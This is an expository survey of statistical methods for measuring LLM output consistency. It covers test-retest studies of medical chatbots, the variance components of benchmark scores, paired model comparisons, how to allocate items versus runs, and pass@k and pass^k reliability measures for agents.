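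Variance estimates for a facet are poor when the study includes only two or three examples of it. With three scoring models, Kishore's 95% interval for the variance in their strictness ran from 0.02 to 4.14. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), coefficients from simulated studies with three wordings of the scoring instructions ranged from 0.667 at the 5th percentile to 0.988 at the 95th, although the underlying variances were the same each time. One solution is to treat the judges as fixed, as ICC(3,1) does, and limit the conclusions to them. In Kishore's example, treating the three models as fixed raises the coefficient for the 4 × 3 × 1 design from 0.93 to 0.98, but we can't infer from the higher figure how a fourth model would score the same texts.

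## Test-retest studies of medical chatbots

Patients ask chatbots whether to see a doctor about a symptom, and clinicians use them to check prescriptions or suggest treatments. To find out whether the answers stay the same, medical researchers usually apply the test-retest design they use for questionnaires and rating scales. They give the model the same cases in two or more rounds, separated by a stated interval. Clinicians then rate the answers without knowing which model or round produced them, and the researchers report agreement between rounds separately from agreement between raters.

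Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) followed this design closely in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They compiled 150 questions that patients might ask about respiratory problems, a third of which described emergencies. They put every question to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 between 1 and 5 July 2026, and again between 11 and 15 July. They started a new conversation for each question and switched off memory features where the website allowed it. Two respiratory physicians independently rated all 900 answers, and a third settled the important disagreements.

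### From patients to models

When people take a test twice, the interval has to be long enough for them to forget their first answers but short enough that their condition doesn't change. A model in a fresh session has no memory of the first round, so the second round can follow immediately. Waiting gives the provider time to update the model, and an update would mix drift with run-to-run inconsistency in the results. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* (2026) used a three-day interval partly to make such an update less likely.

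Xiao and colleagues used the chatbots' public websites, which display only a model's name, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbots changed in the ten days between the start of one round and the start of the next. For this reason, they don't attribute the differences between rounds to chance alone. Several runs within each round would have helped to separate chance from changes to the chatbots.

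Raters, unlike the model, can remember what they read. A physician who recognises a question may grade the second answer to match the first, so it still matters that researchers shuffle the answers and hide which round each one came from.

Repeating a question costs very little, but rating the answers is expensive if physicians have to read every one. Studies with more runs therefore tend to restrict the answers. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (2026) ran each case ten times and made the models choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* (2026) used the same three categories, and also ran each case ten times because different users may receive different advice for the same input. Software sorted nearly all the answers, and the researchers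 classified the remaining 61 by hand. However, three categories can't capture a change in medication advice or a missing warning sign.

### Clinically meaningful differences

Clinical researchers have to decide which differences between two answers count. After the individual ratings, the reviewers in the respiratory study saw the two answers to each question side by side and put the pair into one of four categories:

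- *Completely consistent* answers give the same interpretation, urgency and main recommendation.
- *Substantially consistent* answers differ only in wording or secondary details, and a patient would do the same thing after reading either.
- *Clinically meaningfully different* answers differ in urgency, treatment, medication advice or anything else that could change what the patient does.
- *Contradictory* answers give opposing interpretations or incompatible recommendations.

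Pairs of answers in the first two categories count as clinically consistent. This classification depends on the practical consequence for the patient, as in the loosest rule for the warfarin answers. The researchers also recorded a *major triage inconsistency* when the two answers were at least two steps apart on a five-step scale of urgency, or when one recommended emergency care and the other routine or home care.

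| 150 pairs of answers per model | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically consistent | 141 (94.0%) | 134 (89.3%) | 127 (84.7%) |
| Clinically meaningfully different | 8 (5.3%) | 13 (8.7%) | 18 (12.0%) |
| Contradictory | 1 (0.7%) | 3 (2.0%) | 5 (3.3%) |
| Major triage inconsistency | 2 (1.3%) | 5 (3.3%) | 8 (5.3%) |
| Kappa for clinical acceptability | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

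Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency categories don't separate stable good advice from stable bad advice. However, they also rated whether each answer was clinically acceptable, based on its accuracy, safety, warning signs and urgency. These ratings can be used to estimate how many questions got an unacceptable answer both times. ChatGPT gave 18 unacceptable answers in the first round and 20 in the second. With those totals, a kappa of 0.78 implies that acceptability changed on about seven questions. Subtracting 7 from the 38 unacceptable answers and halving the result gives an estimate of 15 or 16 questions. The same calculation gives 21 or 22 for Gemini and 28 or 29 for Grok.

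Asking again would therefore usually have produced another unacceptable answer. When one answer to a question was unacceptable, the other was too about 82% of the time for ChatGPT, 74% for Gemini and 70% for Grok.

Part of ChatGPT's apparent inconsistency between rounds may come from the physicians' ratings. The two physicians had a kappa of 0.86 for whether the same answer was acceptable, so even a model that repeated itself exactly would score below 1 if a different physician rated each round. Kappa is a share of variance, so with single raters, 14% of the variance would come from the rating and only 8% (0.86 − 0.78) from ChatGPT's own variation, compared with 27% for Grok. This division is rough because the 0.86 covers all three models together and the third physician's decisions probably removed some of the rating noise. Judging the pairs side by side reduces the effect of disagreement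 between raters, since the same reviewers see both answers, but the article doesn't report agreement between raters for that step.

It also doesn't report consistency separately by risk, although all three models did worst on emergencies, where only 78%, 68% and 58% of their first-round answers were acceptable. A model could reach 94% consistency overall while changing its advice mainly on the questions where a change is most dangerous.

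### Small samples and two-round designs

The same research group used almost the same method in *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao 90 questions about depression in people aged 65 or over, then repeated 30 of them, ten from each of three risk levels.

| 30 pairs of answers per model | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
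|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically consistent | 27 (90.0%) | 25 (83.3%) | 22 (73.3%) |
| Contradictory | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Major triage inconsistency | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Kappa for clinical acceptability | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 95% interval for kappa | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.89 | 0.09 to 0.73 |

ChatGPT's kappa interval runs from weak to perfect agreement, and the three models' intervals overlap too much to show which model is most stable. ChatGPT had no contradictions in the second row, but with only 30 pairs, its true rate could be as high as about 11%. Even with 150 pairs, the 95% intervals for contradictory advice in the respiratory study are about 0.1 to 3.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4 to 7.6% for Grok.

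ChatGPT came first and Gemini second in both studies, but the two results only weakly confirm each other. The articles share five of their six authors, and the researchers collected the answers on the same dates, so a flaw in the method or an unusual week at a provider would have affected both.

Other samples are even smaller. *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* (2026) repeated 16 questions about a urological condition after four days and found the same accuracy rating for 14 of them. It describes this as high reproducibility, but the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from 64% to 97%.

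Two rounds are also too few to distinguish a few very unstable questions from many slightly unstable ones. Reviewers found a meaningful difference or a contradiction in 16 of Gemini's 150 pairs of respiratory answers (10.7%). If the model gives each of two kinds of advice half the time on a question, two runs differ with probability 0.5, so 32 such questions would produce 16 differing pairs on average. If it instead gives one kind 90% of the time and the other 10%, two runs differ with probability 0.18, so about 89 such questions would produce the same average. The 10.7% rate could therefore mean that about a fifth of the questions are unstable, or well over half.

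Ten runs would show both kinds of advice on nearly every question of the first type and about 65% of questions of the second type. They would also show which advice most patients would receive, which two differing answers alone cannot show.

In an older study, *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025) ran 20 real cases from a molecular tumour board through the model three times. Such boards are groups of specialists who recommend cancer treatment based on a tumour's genetics. Fleiss' kappa, calculated separately for each case, had a median of 0.51 and ranged from 0.12 to 1.0. In 18 of the 20 cases, repeat runs introduced new classes of drug. The answers were much more consistent for three common cancers with established guidelines, where every run followed the guidelines. They varied most for heavily treated patients and for mutations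 with little evidence behind them.

The inputs were not always identical, because Schmutz and colleagues allowed themselves to point out the error in a further prompt when the model misread or overlooked something important. These corrections could have hidden or added variation. They later reran four of the cases on GPT-4o, and repeated answers from the August 2025 version agreed better with one another. The 0.51 figure is now mainly of historical interest, though it shows that variation can concentrate in the cases where doctors most want help.

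### Stable scores and unstable advice

Many medical studies score each answer and then calculate an intraclass correlation between rounds. This measures how stable the scores are, but the advice can change while its score stays the same.

*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions containing 270 known problems, such as wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations. The test was repeated after 24 hours, and the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) ranged from 0.818 for Doubao to 0.949 for Kimi. The ICC appears to compare the number of known problems that a model found in each prescription. If a prescription contains an overdose and a drug interaction, a model that reports only the overdose in one round and only the interaction in the next scores 1 both times, although a pharmacist would correct a different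 mistake each day. The score also ignores false warnings, so a model could invent a different problem in each round without lowering its ICC.

A model with a high ICC could also miss many of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, detected only 45% of them, although its ICC of 0.936 counted as "excellent". Kimi, the best model, detected 70%.

An ICC on raters' scores can also make a stable model look unreliable. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026), ChatGPT-4's scores changed between rounds on 3 of 40 questions, while those of Microsoft's Bing chatbot changed on 15. But Bing's ICC was slightly higher, at 0.574 compared with 0.541. Such a reversal usually happens because the more stable model's scores hardly differ between questions, which lowers its ICC.

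The choice of ICC also matters. In *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research*, Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues (2025) asked two older models about anatomy images on two occasions, and experts scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. For ChatGPT-4o, the ICC was 0.770 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.625. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they were 0.505 and 0.338. The ICCs are higher because they describe the average of two runs, but a student who asks once needs the figure for a single run. Reversing the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single-run ICC of 0.770 / (2 − 0.770) = 0.626 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.338 for Claude, almost exactly the alphas.

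Different pairs of experts scored the two rounds in that study, although each pair helped settle the other's disagreements. If one pair was stricter, some of the apparent inconsistency came from the experts. Having the same people score both rounds, with the answers shuffled together, would avoid this.

Comparing decisions directly is more informative. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (2026), a model looked for particular cues in the cases of patients awaiting knee replacement. Its overall performance was similar in three runs, but any two runs differed on 3.4% to 4.9% of the 408 classifications. For triage, the equivalent measure is the share of cases in which the recommended level of care changed, with changes between emergency and home care counted separately.

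### Repeated runs and diagnostic accuracy

When a chatbot decides whether a patient needs emergency care, it acts as a diagnostic test. Its *sensitivity* is the share of emergencies it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. Because its answers can vary from run to run, both measures depend on how many times someone asks and how they combine the answers.

Suppose there are 100 emergencies. The model always flags 80 of them and flags each of the other 20 half the time. One run catches 80 + 10 = 90 on average, so its sensitivity is 90%. Someone could instead run the model three times and use one of three rules:

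- If a single flag is enough, the rule misses an unstable case only when all three runs miss it, which has probability 0.5³ = 0.125. It catches 80 + 20 × 0.875 = 97.5 emergencies.
- If at least two runs must flag the case, each unstable case still has an even chance, so the rule catches 90.
- If all three must flag it, the rule catches 80 + 20 × 0.125 = 82.5.

It is tempting to start from the 10% that one run misses and conclude that three runs will all miss only 0.1³, or 0.1%. That would give a sensitivity of 99.9% for the first rule. The calculation assumes that a miss on one run tells us nothing about the next run on the same case, but the misses all fall on the same 20 emergencies. The correct method applies the rule to each case first and then averages:

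sensitivity of any-of-n = mean[1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ]

sensitivity of all-of-n = mean[p_iⁿ]

Here p_i is the probability that one run flags emergency i. Averaging the p_i first gives the wrong answer unless they are all equal.

Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024) describes work on screening programmes that test everyone n times and count a person as positive if at least k results are positive. Lau first worked out the rule for results that are independent once a person's true condition is known, and then for results that are not. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (2022) explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people the first missed. In the example, a second run flags 94% of the emergencies the first run flagged but only 50% of those it missed.

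Catching more emergencies usually means more false alarms. Suppose there are also 100 non-emergency cases. The model never flags 80 of them and flags each of the other 20 half the time.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Sensitivity if errors were independent | Specificity | Specificity if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Any of three | 97.5% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 72.9% |
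| Majority of three | 90% | 97.2% | 90% | 97.2% |
| All three | 82.5% | 72.9% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

The any-of-three rule catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms, and the trade-off depends on how common emergencies are. Among 1,000 patients with 20 emergencies, one run catches 18 on average and raises 98 false alarms. Any-of-three catches 19.5 and raises about 172, or 49 extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm leads to a call from a nurse, but probably not if it sends an ambulance.

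The majority rule changes nothing here because the unstable cases are exactly balanced. In general, voting makes the model's usual answer to each case more likely, so it improves accuracy only where that answer is right. For example, a case that the model flags on 70% of runs is flagged by majority vote 78% of the time, while a case that it flags on 30% of runs is flagged by majority vote only 22% of the time.

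Sensitivity measured in one run can't predict how much repetition will help. A model that always flags the same 90 of 100 emergencies and never flags the other ten has a sensitivity of 90%, and running it three times would leave that figure unchanged under any rule for combining the answers.

Exam data show how far from independent a model's errors are across repeated runs. In *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 3,879 questions from a Chinese qualification exam for laboratory staff. They ran each question three times, at least 24 hours apart, and counted how many times each model answered it incorrectly. Two of the article's tables seem to differ on which counts belong to the exam's third and fourth papers, so the figures below combine all four papers.

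| 3,879 questions, three runs each | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one run | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| Right at least once | 94.3% | 91.5% |
| Right at least twice | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| Right all three times | 89.9% | 84.8% |
| Questions wrong all three times | 220 | 328 |
| The same, if errors were independent | 2 | 6 |

For both models, 72% of wrong answers were on questions that the model got wrong every time. Niu and colleagues interpret these errors as stable gaps in knowledge. Requiring two right answers out of three barely changed the accuracy, whereas it would have raised accuracy to about 98% for DeepSeek and 96% for ChatGPT if errors were independent. The "right at least once" figure is only an upper limit for a multiple-choice exam, because a user who sees different answers doesn't know which one is right. The models may also have seen the public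 exam questions in training, so the results may overstate how stable the answers would be on new questions.

Fleiss' kappa for these runs was between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the paper and the model. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong reproduces most of these values from the published counts, but this scoring doesn't register any switches between wrong options.

Some studies combine repeated runs into a single accuracy figure. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (2026) ran 23 models three times per case and counted a case as correct if at least two runs matched the experts. It usefully separated unanimous results from two-to-one results, and cases the model rated too urgent from those it rated not urgent enough. But its headline accuracy applies to running the model three times and taking a majority vote, so a clinic that plans to run it once needs the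 average accuracy of single runs instead.

Patients can apply these rules without meaning to. Someone who asks three times and goes to hospital if any answer recommends it is using any-of-three. Someone who keeps asking in the hope of reassurance, and stays at home if any answer is reassuring, is using all-three. In the example, using all-three would cut the model's sensitivity from 90% to 82.5%.

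## How sampling variance enters a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average over items, and sometimes over repeated runs. A second test could give a different score because the model answers the same items differently, or because the evaluator uses different items. The one-way model behind the intraclass correlation (ICC) separates these two sources of variance, with an item effect a_i of variance σ_b² and a run effect of variance σ_w². Suppose a test has n items and the model answers each one T times (T is not temperature here).

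1. Averaging the T runs on one item leaves a_i unchanged, because every run faces the same item. It reduces the variance of the run noise to σ_w²/T.
2. Averaging over n independent items divides both variances by n.

The variance of the mean score is therefore

Var(mean) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

The second term alone gives the uncertainty in the score if the same items are run again. The uncertainty for new items of the same kind includes both terms. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra items reduce both.

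NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Each needs its own confidence interval, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two tests with the same average accuracy can also differ in how much of their variance comes from repeated runs and how much from differences between questions. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about small tables and a set of logical arguments to check. Compared with the logic results, the table results varied less between runs of the same problem but more from one problem to the next. Repeating runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more.

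Some evaluators test only m of a benchmark's N items to estimate the score on all N. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the item term for this case as (1 − m/N)σ_b²/m, which is zero when m = N.

### Treating every answer as independent

A common mistake is to count all nT answers as separate observations and calculate the standard error as √[p̄(1 − p̄)/(nT)], where p̄ is the accuracy. Mustahsan and colleagues give this pooled formula in their methods, and their GAIA results show how badly it can fail. GPT-4o averaged 22.7% on the 53 Level 1 questions over 64 runs, a total of 3,392 answers.

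| Method | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Run noise only, for the same 53 questions | √[σ_w²/(nT)] | ±0.9 points |
| Pooled formula | √[p̄(1 − p̄)/(nT)] | ±1.4 points |
| Item-level formula, for new questions like these | √[variance of the item means / n] | ±8.5 points |

The pooled margin of error is too wide for rerunning the same questions and too narrow by a factor of six for new ones. Mustahsan and colleagues publish an interval of 14.0 to 31.4%, which matches the item-level formula apart from a small allowance for the limited number of questions.

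The item-level formula treats the 53 question averages as the data. It needs no separate estimate of the run noise, because the variance of those averages already includes the noise that remains after averaging over runs.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) notes that Hurlbert named the pooling mistake "sacrificial pseudoreplication" and that survey statisticians measure its size with Kish's design effect. When every question has the same number of runs, T, the design effect is 1 + ICC × (T − 1). With an ICC of 0.561 and 64 runs, it is about 36, so the 3,392 answers are equivalent to about 93 independent ones. The square root of 36 accounts for the sixfold gap between the two margins.

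With one run per question, the pooled formula correctly gives a margin of ±11.3 points. Adding 63 more runs per question reduces the true margin only to ±8.5, but the margin from the pooled formula keeps shrinking towards zero as runs are added.

Some leaderboards report only the spread between reruns, which leaves out the variance from the choice of items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals, which covered only reruns, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Wider intervals that also accounted for the choice of tasks and the software the models worked through separated none of the pairs.

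### The standard treatment

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical population. Most later work on error bars for language models builds on this paper. Under this approach, the standard error comes from each question's mean score, as in the last row of the table.

How much repeated runs reduce the variance of the score depends on the relative sizes of σ_b² and σ_w². In one of Miller's examples, the per-item probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. Two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. When the model answers in a single token, the evaluator can remove the run noise by using the probability of the correct token as the score. This doesn't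 work for models that reason before they answer.

Questions can also depend on one another. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which treats passages as the independent units. On results from Anthropic's models, it was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error for DROP and 1.88 times for MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics problems in several languages.

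Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, attributes the threefold figure to sampling the same item repeatedly, but it comes from the shared passages. The same correction also applies to repeated runs, with each item treated as a cluster, and the GAIA example shows that repeated runs can have an even larger effect. If a test has both shared passages and repeated runs, each cluster should be a passage with all its questions and runs.

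Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. Suppose the questions in the example are true/false and the model answers in one token. At temperature zero, every per-item probability becomes 0 or 1, so the within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total was already 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so a single run estimates accuracy on new questions with the same uncertainty as before, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If the original probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected accuracy rises from 67% to 75%.

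With agents, lowering the temperature can shift the score much more and may not reduce the noise at all. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter model, solved 34.4% at its recommended temperature of 1 and 19.2% at temperature 0, using the same scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools). The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 percentage points at both settings.

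### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract their scores item by item and calculate the standard error from the differences. For models A and B, the variance of the mean difference is

[σ_bA² + σ_bB² − 2Cov(a_A, a_B)]/n + (σ_wA² + σ_wB²)/(nT)

If the same items tend to be hard for both models, the covariance is positive and this *paired comparison* removes much of the item variance. It doesn't reduce the run noise, because the two models' random draws are unrelated. Run noise can therefore account for most of the uncertainty in the difference between two scores, even when it is a small part of the uncertainty in each score.

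Miller illustrates this with 198 questions, evenly spread probabilities of a correct answer for both models, and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The paper reports that going from one run to ten reduces the difference the test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, it uses 1/9 for the paired item variance, which should be 1/12, and the corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects the paper's advice that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions, which is based on a calculation that 969 are needed to detect a three-point difference without run noise. The corrected number is 727.

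In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025, since revised), Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and measured "prediction noise" (within-item) separately from "data noise" (between-item).

The total noise was predictable from accuracy alone. For models of similar ability answering each item once, the standard error of the paired difference is about √[p̄(1 − p̄)/n], the same as for one model's score. Wang explains this with a simple statistical model in which the per-item probabilities of a correct answer follow a Beta(p̄, 1 − p̄) distribution, which puts most items near 0 or 1. Half the variance of a single answer then lies within items, so the ICC is 0.5. If two models have the same probability on every item, the between-item variance cancels in the difference, and the within-item variances of the two models add up to p̄(1 − p̄).

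Real models don't match item for item, but prediction noise still usually exceeded data noise in the paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the items was typically less than half the standard error due to the runs. HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, illustrates the effect on a comparison between two models that are about 50% accurate.

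| Method | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

The large gain requires both pairing and averaging, because pairing alone leaves the run noise and averaging alone leaves the differences in item difficulty. These thresholds apply to the observed difference. For the observed difference to have an 80% chance of crossing the threshold, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the threshold.

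Pairing helps most when the models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The item noise in the difference was about a sixth of the run noise. An unpaired analysis couldn't separate the two models. Pairing gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Estimating item noise this small requires subtracting the leftover run noise, as in the estimate of σ_b² for the ICC. Without this correction, estimates from five runs on MATH500 had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

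On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 but not at 0.2. Wang also found that the Beta model fits poorly when models score close to chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. All the data come from tests of correctness, and the analysis doesn't adjust for clustered questions.

Paired comparison also requires results for each item, which many developers don't publish. Chandrahas had only the overall MMLU scores of nine older models, so had to use an unpaired test. After correction for the 36 possible comparisons, 3 of the 8 gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, even though the benchmark has 14,042 questions. A paired test might have found some of those gaps significant.

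### More items or more runs

Mustahsan and colleagues advise evaluators to add items before adding runs, while Wang recommends averaging many runs. Both are right under different constraints. Suppose two similar models are each about 50% accurate, with a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.10. In the paired difference, the item variance drops to 0.05 and the run variances add up to 0.20. The table gives 95% margins in percentage points.

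| Items × runs | One model's score, new items | Difference, new items | Difference, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | ±6.9 | ±6.9 | ±6.2 |
| 200 × 5 | ±5.7 | ±4.2 | ±2.8 |
| 200 × 50 | ±5.4 | ±3.2 | ±0.9 |
| 1,000 × 1 | ±3.1 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 |

The second and fourth rows both use 1,000 answers per model. For a fixed number of answers B = nT, the run term is σ_w²/B however the evaluator divides the answers between items and repeated runs. Only the item term changes, and it is smallest when the evaluator uses as many items as possible. This holds for score differences as well as single scores. Mustahsan and colleagues make this argument, which applies whenever unused items are available and only need to be run.

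*Hidden Measurement Error* compared ways of using the same number of model calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation guided by estimates of the variance components, which used its calls on new questions first. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. The guided allocation then varied the wording of the prompt, and with large call budgets its error was about half that of asking each question once.

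Wang's advice applies when no more items can be added, as on any fixed benchmark. With 200 items, increasing the number of runs from one to fifty cuts the margin of error for the difference between two scores by more than half, but cuts the margin for a single score by only about a fifth. Even with unlimited runs on 200 items, the difference would still have a margin of ±3.1 points, the same as with one run on 1,000 items.

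New items usually cost money to write and check. If an item costs c_item and one run costs c_run, the total is n(c_item + T × c_run), and the variance is smallest for a given total when

T = √[(c_item / c_run) × (run variance / item variance)]

Suppose the team comparing these two models has $7,000. Each new item costs $25 to write, and running both models on it once costs $1. The formula gives √(25 × 0.20/0.05) = 10 runs per item.

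| Runs per item | Items affordable | Margin for the difference, new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | ±6.0 |
| 10 | 200 | ±3.7 |
| 50 | 93 | ±4.7 |

If the items already existed and cost nothing, the formula would give a value below one, so one run per item would be best. The two variances have to come from earlier results or a small pilot with at least two runs per item.

Another reason to repeat at least some items is that, with one run per item, an evaluator can calculate the margin of error for new items but can't tell how much of it comes from variation between runs. Cheng, Du and colleagues studied this problem in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) for a fixed set of 880 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, with five planned runs on each. If all five runs agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact score for the full plan, but an evaluator with only one run per task can't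 know this.

Cheng and colleagues therefore used their 1,100 runs to run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. Rare disagreement between the two runs of a task justified a narrower interval. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower on average than the one from 1,100 runs drawn at random from the whole plan, with a median reduction of 30.6%. These intervals apply to the score on the planned runs, not to new tasks.

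Averaging enough runs can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on every true/false question. Enough runs will show that the second is better, but both would score 100% if each answer were decided by a majority vote over many runs. Whether a one-point gain matters depends on how people will use the model.

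### A gap smaller than one model's gap from itself

Bjarnason and colleagues also tested Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model from Mistral, in the same scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview had scored 34.4%. Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% over ten runs, half a point higher. Single runs of DeepSWE-preview ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%, a spread of 5.4 points.

Both models had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, as Wang's Beta model predicts for 500 tasks at this accuracy. Two runs of the same model would differ by 1.7 points on average, more than three times the gap between the models. If the ten-run averages were the true success rates, comparing one run of each model would rank the weaker one first about 41% of the time.

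Even ten runs are too few to tell which model scores higher on these tasks, since the 95% interval for Devstral-2's lead is about −0.8 to 1.8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs per model and a one-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, detecting a half-point difference takes about 142 runs, or 71,000 task attempts, per model.

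All that work would show only which model does better on these 500 tasks. If the item variance of the difference were 0.05, as in the budget example, the margin for new tasks could not fall below about ±2 points, however many runs the evaluator added. The near tie is also specific to the scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it. In a simpler scaffold that neither model had trained on, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%.

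## Measures of succeeding every time

Suppose two agents each solve 80% of a set of 100 tasks on average. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run. A company could find A's 20 failures by testing and give those tasks to people. Agent B may fail any task on any run, even one it has just solved several times.

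Two measures tell the agents apart. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. Averaged over the tasks, they are

pass@k = mean[1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

pass^k = mean[p_i^k]

These are the any-of-n and all-of-n rules from the triage example, applied to success instead of emergency flags.

| Runs (k) | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
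|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |

For two runs, pass^2 equals the average accuracy minus the average within-item variance. That variance is zero for A and 0.16 for B, so pass^2 is 0.80 for A and 0.64 for B. The same calculation on the GAIA results used for the earlier intraclass correlations gives a Level 3 pass^2 of about 35% for GPT-5 and 2% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-5's runs disagreed more often.

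### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

If c of n runs on a task succeeded, the unbiased estimates for that task are

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula gives the share of those groups in which every run succeeded, and the second gives the share with at least one success. The probability that all k independent runs in a group succeed is p_i^k, so the expected value of the first formula is also p_i^k. Both formulas apply only when each task has at least k runs.

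Suppose an airline's agent handles the same refund request correctly on three of five runs. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes and nine contain at least one, so the estimates are 0.3 for pass^2 and 0.9 for pass@2. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2. This shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, and the error grows with k. For one of Agent B's tasks, with five runs and k = 4, the shortcut gives 0.52 on average, while the true value is 0.41.

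The estimate for a whole test is the mean over its tasks, and its margin of error comes from the variation between tasks, as with an average score. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success. The version of the all-runs measure in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires a correct final state and no side effects, so an agent that books the right flight but cancels another one fails.

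### Outcomes, actions and costs

Two successful runs can still differ in what the agent did and how much it cost. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured variation in success, actions and cost for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 165 GAIA questions and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it and kept the default settings for reasoning models.

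- *Outcome consistency* measures whether the runs on a task agree in succeeding or failing. If p̂ is the observed success rate, the score is (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks. It equals 1 when all the runs succeed or all fail.
- *Trajectory consistency* compares the agent's actions in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs. The other compares their order, by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file and calculates on one run, and opens the file, searches and calculates on the next. The two runs score 1 for the types of action but only 0.33 for their order.
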